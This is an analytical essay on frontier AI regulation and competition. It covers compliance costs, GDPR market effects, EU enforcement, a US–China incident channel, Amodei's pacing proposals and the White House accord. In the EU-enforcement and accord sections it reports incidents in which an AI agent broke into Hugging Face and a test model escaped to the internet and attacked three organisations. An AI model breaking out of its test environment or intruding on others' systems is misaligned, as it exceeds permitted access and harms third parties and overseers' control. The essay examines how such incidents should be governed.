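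A fixed cost, such as a yearly bill of $10 million, does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it matters only if it makes a company close or discourages one from starting. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs has focused on variable costs, which grow with output. AI rules can impose both kinds. A test before release is a fixed cost, while monitoring what a model does for every customer costs more as the number of customers grows.

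Under this theory, an expensive rule can still be legitimate. Salop and Scheffman allow that customers may gain from a costly measure if it makes the product worth more to them, as a credible safety test could. Compliance costs will seldom decide who reaches the frontier, because $10 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They do more damage when a legislature applies frontier rules to companies far behind the frontier.

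Delay can be a bigger obstacle than fees. A large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits 60 days for a test, but a start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell must raise another $10 million from investors to cover the wait.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies collect and share personal data, and it affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting and audience measurement. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. They made their connection appear to come from France so that websites would treat them as visitors protected by the law.

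A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so a measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because of Google and Facebook. The increase did not depend on whether a website asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites themselves chose the larger vendors. A website might prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less likely to cause legal trouble.

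By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising, the category regulators examined most closely, was the exception. Concentration there rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so many websites may have decided it was safe to bring back their old vendors. Vendor use had also been growing for more than a decade, which could explain part of the recovery.

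Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law also covered foreign websites that served people in the EU. They also did not observe prices, so they could not show whether the remaining vendors exploited their position. The study is good evidence that a protective law can push customers towards large suppliers, at least for a time, but weak evidence of lasting harm.

The GDPR is a limited parallel for AI because it applies to companies of every size, whereas a law on frontier testing might apply to five. But customers' motive for favouring well-known suppliers under the GDPR could carry over to AI. A hospital that is liable for the model it uses may choose the best-known developer simply to protect itself. A public register of test results would help, since the hospital could see that a smaller developer's model had passed the same test. New rules can also create business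 for newcomers. Websites' use of privacy tools more than doubled after the GDPR, and compulsory testing could similarly increase demand for companies that test AI.

### Aidan Gomez's objection

The day after Amodei published his September essay, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, responded in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He agreed that AI needs safeguards but objected that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies would define them for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances. He called this a cartel. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote his further complaint that these companies are all "based in one country".

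Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It gave official status to three rating agencies and published no criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were again only three, and they went on to give their highest rating to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. The lack of published criteria only partly explains why there were so few agencies, because the commission did admit a few more and mergers then removed them. But the case shows how hard it is to reopen a market. Congress created a public route to registration in 2006, and the same three agencies still issue more than 90% of ratings.

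His other precedent is the EU's 1985 antitrust exemption for car manufacturers, which let them control who sold and serviced their cars. They had argued that cars were complex and that safety depended on qualified dealers. But the exemption had an end date. The European Commission replaced it with a second in 1995, and when that expired in 2002, a third gave independent garages much better access to technical information. The case therefore supports limiting how long such exemptions last, as well as being suspicious of companies that ask for them.

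Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument. Cohere sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers, and Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* that it saw "huge" interest from customers after the US government blocked Anthropic's latest models in June. Cohere is also not a typical small company, since Fortune (2026) put its value at around $20 billion once it combines with the German developer Aleph Alpha.

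A law that binds only developers at the frontier would partly answer Gomez, as well as FTC chairman Ferguson's warning about incumbents, because it would deal with most of the worry about cost. But Gomez is right that companies below the threshold need a say in writing the standard, even while they are free to ignore it. A developer that reaches the frontier next year will have to follow a text that its competitors drafted this year, and customers may demand compliance before the law requires it.

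### Ways to protect new entrants

| Remedy | How it helps a newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on computing power | A developer knows before training whether the rule applies | Better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing |
| Threshold based on revenue | The cost stays small relative to income | It misses a developer with rich investors and no product yet |
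| Threshold based on capability | The rule applies only to models that could do serious harm | Someone has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing |
| Publicly funded tests | A small developer avoids most of the fixed cost | Developers may have to queue |
| Seats on standards committees | Newcomers can object to requirements that suit only incumbents | Small companies can rarely spare the staff |
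| Expiry dates | An outdated requirement lapses unless someone defends it | Developers may stall until the rule runs out |

Existing laws set thresholds mainly by computing power and revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For those developers, a $10 million compliance cost would be less than 2% of revenue. But a developer just below the threshold has a reason to stay there, so duties should increase in steps.

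A legislature can get most of the benefit of a capability threshold by regulating in two stages. Training above a set amount of computing would trigger a short test, paid for by a public fund, and only models that showed a dangerous ability would face the full requirements. The computing limit should be low enough to cover models distilled from a more powerful one, since distillation needs far less computing than training from scratch. Many harmless models would then have to take the test, which is acceptable if it is free for developers and takes days rather than months.

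The levy on developers could pay for these tests if the regulator charged it as a share of revenue. At 0.1%, the large developer in the earlier example would pay $10 million and the small one $50,000. The large developer would pay for tests of its competitors' models, but it would also benefit from them, because a disaster caused by a small developer could bring stricter rules for everyone.

Committee seats matter most to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Suppose a standard requires every developer to be able to withdraw a model within an hour. A company that runs its model on its own computers can already do this, but a developer that publishes weights never can, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The requirement may be justified for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but for an ordinary model it would just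 remove a competitor, and an open-weight developer on the committee would notice that difference immediately.

Open-weight developers are not always small, however. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that most of the biggest AI companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open-weight models in July 2026. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies can run their own models. A committee should therefore reserve some seats for small companies and others for open-weight developers, and pay the small companies for their time.

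Expiry dates suit a law's numerical thresholds better than its duties. If the 10²⁶ threshold expired every two years unless renewed or changed, the regulator would have to check whether it still separated frontier models from the rest. The duty to test should continue in the meantime.

### Are fewer developers easier to govern?

A regulator with 50 inspectors can assign ten to each of five developers, but only two to each of 25. Specialists are scarce, so this is an advantage of a concentrated industry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually made a disaster more likely, which also gives some support to having few developers.

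Penalties become harder to use as the number of developers falls. Closing one of 25 equally large developers removes 4% of the supply, while closing one of five removes 20%. In accounting, Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after American prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, which left four large auditors. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted that it had sold illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of standing trial, partly, by most accounts, because they feared leaving big companies with only three auditors to choose from.

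A handful of developers can also coordinate more easily, and the government may come to depend on them for defence and public services. A developer in that position can refuse an inspector's request with little to fear. Concentration therefore makes enforcement harder, even though fewer developers are easier to inspect. A legislature can pay for more inspectors, but it cannot quickly replace a developer that the country relies on. It should not accept barriers to entry just to make inspection easier, and antitrust authorities should be wary of letting one frontier developer buy another.

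### When strict rules spread abroad

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that strict rules in a large market can spread to other places, which he called the California effect. From 1970, American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Companies often threaten to leave places that regulate them strictly, but carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits. By 1990, Congress had raised the national standard to California's level. German carmakers that exported to California then supported stricter limits in Europe, partly because French and Italian makers of small cars would find them harder to meet. The stricter limits raised rivals' costs and also gave Europeans cleaner air.

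Vogel contrasted this with the way American states compete to register companies. A company can register in Delaware, whose rules managers like, and keep selling everywhere else. Companies leave when they can move the regulated activity without losing customers, but stay when the rule applies to whatever they sell in a market they are unwilling to give up.

A rule that applies only to data centres within a country's borders gives developers a reason to train their models elsewhere. A rule that applies to every model sold in the country is harder to avoid, but developers may keep one version for that market and another for everyone else. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in the EU, and meeting the EU's safety rule costs $300 million there or $350 million worldwide. If maintaining a separate European version costs another $100 million, the developer will save $50 million by following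 the rule everywhere.

If the rule delays each release by a month, and a month's delay outside the EU would cost the developer $500 million, the developer will release on time elsewhere and make Europeans wait. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. European requirements for tests and security are therefore more likely to spread abroad than European limits on speed, which need agreement between governments.

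Rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them. Johnson and colleagues note that the GDPR served as a model for privacy laws in Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states. A foreign developer then has less to gain by leaving.

### What the EU can now do to a foreign developer

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission says they apply to developers based anywhere, whether they sell their models or give them away. *Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can hold talks with the developer first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding.

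These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer that earns 30% of its revenue in the EU, a 3% fine equals a tenth of a year's European revenue. For one that earns 5% there, it equals 60%. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share, and suspected this was because GDPR fines also depend on worldwide revenue. Such fines give foreign companies a strong reason to comply, but a company with few European customers may decide to leave instead.

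The Commission's first enforcement test under the AI Act concerns events outside the EU market. In October it sent questions to OpenAI about the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

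*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

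Both companies in the case answered the regulator, which shows that access to a large market can help a regulator get information about work in another country. If the research exemption protects the companies, the EU could amend the law so that developers may sell a model in Europe only if they meet security requirements while testing it. The requirement should cover only frontier developers, because university researchers also rely on the exemption and pose much less danger.

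### Weights that anyone can download

Market access is a weaker tool against open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The AI Act covers free models if a developer supplies them "in the course of a commercial activity", according to the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. But a developer that gives its model away may earn little in Europe, and if it has no office or property there, the Commission could struggle to collect a fine.

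| Target | What a large market can achieve | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A model that a foreign developer runs on its own computers | The developer restricts or withdraws the service | Users who connect through another country |
| A new open-weight model | The developer tests it first, to keep business customers | Copies on websites abroad |
| Weights that people have already downloaded | Companies stop selling products built on them | Private copies, including those that criminals use |
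| Research and training abroad | The developer answers questions and adopts safeguards | Developers that do not need the market |

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The government could ask for this only because Anthropic runs the models itself and has not published their weights.

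A regulator can still require businesses in its own territory, such as cloud companies, banks and hospitals, to use only models that have passed a test, whoever made them. That would reduce accidents and most commercial misuse, but it would not stop a criminal with a private copy and enough computing power. One market also cannot put enough pressure on developers abroad by itself. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, which gives its developers customers outside Europe and the United States.

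A ban on all Chinese open-weight models would be a mistake. Start-ups use free models to build products without paying a frontier developer, so a ban would raise their costs and protect the incumbents. A regulator should instead exclude individual models that fail a published test. It should apply the same test to American and European models, or companies will reasonably suspect it of protecting local industry.

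### Incident reports between Washington and Beijing

Market access cannot reach every developer, so some risks need an agreement between governments. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled AI talks for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article reported no major breakthroughs. One analyst had expected the two governments to try to define a frontier model, but the announced steps were more modest. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said that it must develop under human control.

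An incident channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation could calm the situation if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation. California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports is too long for this, and the reports go to the state rather than to Washington. The channel would be much more useful if federal law required developers to report any intrusion into a foreign system within hours.

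Amodei welcomed the channel in November but wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China. Export controls on advanced chips restrict what a developer can buy, so they can slow a Chinese developer even if it has no Western customers. They are also a clear case of raising rivals' costs, which benefits American developers. The security argument may still be right, but officials should not rely on those developers to judge how strict the controls need to be.

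Huamani and Chan report that in September Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A general slowdown would be hardest. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a coordinated slowdown is "highly unrealistic" given the current state of the world, and suggests that governments make developers liable for harm or limit their access to electricity and water.

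Wachter is probably right about a general slowdown, because each government would have to inspect the other's data centres to verify that it had stopped. Testing published models is much easier. The American testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 by downloading them, without permission from the company or Beijing. The two governments could agree on a common test for help with biological weapons, which neither wants terrorists to have, and each could check the other's open-weight models against it. These checks would happen after publication, when a dangerous model could no longer be recalled, unless both governments also required their own developers to pass the test before publishing the weights.

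## Judging a real case: the 2026 pacing plans and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development, and in November he followed it with proposals for a law. Between the two essays, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies police themselves.

### The September plan

The plan has three steps, which developers and governments could work on at the same time. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreement difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

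Amodei does not want to stop training models. He thinks the slowdown people called for in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Today's models are far better subjects for that research. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers use it to work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend.

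The benefit therefore depends on what developers do with the time. A developer could delay its next model, keep all its staff working on capabilities and be hardly any safer when the delay ends. A regulator that enforces a slowdown should also check how many people and how much computing power the developer moves to safety work.

### What six companies signed

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document that includes a page of signatures.

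Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that follow:

1. Companies "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking other systems.
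2. They "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. They "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The words "as intended" weaken the outside audit, because the company decides what it intends. An auditor could find that a weak test works as intended and give the company a clean report. Outside certification of chemical companies' management systems had a similar limit.

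The promise about hacking follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord does not limit the pace of AI development, and its examples do not include AI that speeds up AI research, which was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with the companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed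 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The four layers carry little antitrust risk because each company still decides alone what to build and when to release it. The regular meetings need more care because Trump's signature does not exempt them from the Sherman Act, and because six established companies could write standards that suit themselves. Publishing the draft standards and inviting smaller developers to the meetings would reduce both problems.

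In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Only 17 days after Amodei's first essay, six companies had accepted outside evaluation in principle. Congress could hardly have passed a law that quickly.

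### The November principles

Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, give its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
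2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them "roughly employee-like access".
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future models.
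5. **Pacing.** A developer could pass set levels of capability only if its safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block internal use fills the gap left by limits on release dates. Amodei would have developers share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", wording that could leave regulators out. Legislators should require sharing with both, because an evaluator cannot order a developer to do anything.

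Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect developers from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These terms count against the suspicion that Amodei only wants to shut out competitors, since a company with that aim would more likely ask for a federal rule that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei's terms would also let states act if a president or the industry weakened the federal regulator.

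### How a waiting period slows research

AI already contributes to its own improvement in modest ways, such as by writing code that filters training data. In the extreme case, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He proposes separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

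A developer can keep using its older models during the wait, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. Suppose the new model makes research k times as fast. In a wait of W days, the developer does work that the new model would have finished in W/k days, so the delay is

W − W/k = W(1 − 1/k).

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
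|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Under the rule, developers therefore lose little by waiting when a new model is a small improvement, and most when it would transform research, which is when a regulator most needs the time. The rule also limits how fast generations can follow each other. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be about four generations a year, compared with about 26 if the wait were 14 days.

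The hard part is deciding which models have to wait. A developer could improve its models in small steps, none of which produces a much more capable model, so the law should add up all the improvements since the last wait. It must also say whether to compare a model with the developer's own previous one or with the best in the industry. If only models that beat the whole industry had to wait, the leader would wait while a competitor caught up. That would help keep the market open, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Comparing each model with its developer's previous one would treat all developers alike.

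Pacing also needs a measure of capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a yardstick based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A regulator could easily calculate it on text that no developer had seen. But later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity cannot replace tests for particular dangers. Measuring whether safety has kept up is even harder, because experts disagree about how to do it.

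### What Anthropic did without a law

On 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, which does not apply to safety and security research. It also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

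Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others were moving, according to Parekh. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but a regulator should learn this kind of fact before the company announces it. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

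Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his own company waits 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. That explanation is plausible, and it supports the case for a common rule, because even the chief executive who proposed the longer wait has not adopted it alone.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, Anthropic would delay the loss of control by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continued during the waits and each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 42 days.

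Häggström is right about the waiting period, but the delay to pre-training is also at least 42 days, and Anthropic accepted it all at once. Amodei points out that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

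### Scoring the accord and the principles

The table scores both texts on the six parts of governance capacity. A 0 means the text would give a public authority nothing, a 1 means it would help in part, and a 2 means it would provide most of what the authority needs.

| Part | The accord | The five principles, if Congress enacted them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | **0.** Auditors report to the company's board, and nobody has to report to the government. | **2.** Developers would assess risks from the start of training and disclose serious incidents. |
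| Expertise | **1.** Evaluators would gain experience that a future regulator could hire. | **1.** Licensed testers would supply skills, but the agency would need its own experts to judge their work. |
| Legal authority | **0.** No official gains the power to order anything. | **2.** The government could block releases, training and internal use. |
| Independence | **0.** No agency gains protection from the companies or the president. | **1.** A defined procedure would make favouritism harder, but the president could still dismiss the agency's head. |
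| Time to act | **0.** Companies choose their own release dates and owe no notice. | **2.** Testers would have 60 to 90 days before a new model could speed up the next one. |
| Usable sanctions | **0.** A company that breaks its promise pays no fine. | **1.** Blocking a model suits a serious danger but is too harsh for a late report, so the law would also need fines. |

The accord scores 1 out of 12 and the principles 9, but the comparison is biased towards the principles. The companies have signed the accord, whereas the principles are one chief executive's outline, and legislators could weaken every clause. If Congress made the accord's four layers compulsory, with fines, its scores for legal authority and sanctions would rise, but auditors' reports would still go only to the companies' boards. The law could also require auditors to send the same reports to a regulator, which would take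 one more sentence and add almost nothing to the law's cost.

Under the accord, only the developer can stop a release. The board committee could press the chief executive to hold back a model, but directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The government restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, so it has some power without the accord. But it acted without the defined procedure that Amodei wants, and developers and the public had to guess its reasons.

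If Meta dismissed its outside auditor next year, no agency could fine it for breaking the accord, and the other five companies would risk an antitrust suit if they punished it together. The expected fine is therefore zero, and in the earlier example of two developers, checking was worthwhile only if that fine exceeded 20.

Existing law offers a partial substitute. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke promises about privacy. Investors could sue a listed company that falsely told them it followed the accord. Both would need a specific promise to enforce, and "robust internal controls" is too vague to be much use.

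The accord gives the government no information that it could not already ask for. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). A meeting with the leading companies in August produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the rulebook, which displeased smaller developers.

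The accord may still help the government indirectly, because audits create records that a congressional committee can subpoena. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027.

### The argument over self-policing

David Sacks maintained that companies worried about speed were free to slow down without a new framework. He had also opposed Trump's June order. CGTN (2026) reports that he warned the president the order would hurt the United States in its race with China, and called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

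Sacks has a point, since nobody needed Washington's permission to delay a model, and Anthropic has now delayed one. But Anthropic's delay does not bind its competitors. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieved about a quarter of what a common limit would. Altman, who also supports pacing, wanted federal requirements but saw no need to wait for them, a position between those of Sacks and Amodei.

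Dave Karpf denied that the industry could police itself. His objection is stronger against the accord than against Amodei's plan, because no public authority backs the accord's evaluators. By November, Amodei largely agreed with Karpf, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. They still disagree mainly about whether a leading developer should be trusted to design the rules.

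Microsoft, whose chief executive had backed Amodei's September essay, has also gone beyond the accord. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which the company published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and proposes a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft sells other companies' models as well as its own, and customers might buy more of them if the government had tested them, but that does not make the proposal bad.

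Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of Amodei's legislation but doubts the theory behind it. In his reading, Amodei has to believe that careful management and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify building it. Mowshowitz thinks the best current safety practices are still badly inadequate. If he is right, spreading them is a weak reason to race to the frontier, especially since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can spread them too. Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's evidence from recruitment. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice as their reason for joining, and other companies may then overestimate how much it matters.

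The evidence on speed supports Mowshowitz's description of Anthropic as racing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's calls to slow down with METR's finding that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though she did not work on METR's report or see the unredacted version.

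Anthropic's competitors may be accelerating just as quickly, so METR's finding does not show that Anthropic is less safe than they are. Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pre-training 25 days after METR published the finding. The delay partly addresses the criticism, but it is small next to a doubling of speed, because a developer working at twice its earlier rate can do six weeks of work at the old pace in three.

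Some critics want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop outright, a position they call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have replied to him. The case for stopping depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and whether governments or competitors would follow. Tests and incident reports are useful whichever side is right, so a regulator can require them before the argument is settled.

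### Compliance and legislation since September

Anthropic has done the most visible work on outside evaluation, by admitting Accenture and METR. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research test its internal monitoring. But Amodei and Altman had promised to admit evaluators before they heard of any accord, and OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024. A company could therefore meet several of the accord's terms without changing anything. No agency collects reports on the other signatories, so outsiders must rely on what each one announces. An annual letter from each company that names its auditor and the date of its last audit would at least show which layers exist.

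The accord also did not change federal policy. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. By early December, Congress had not turned either the accord or Amodei's principles into law. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has said that AI will be a top priority for the new majority.

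Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

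Cohen's forecast is more likely to be right for a bill that contains all five principles. A narrower bill might have a better chance if it started with the accord's four layers and required auditors to send their reports to a federal agency. To block it, Trump would have to veto controls he had signed in a document that allowed for turning them into law. Six of the companies would also find it hard to claim that they couldn't comply.
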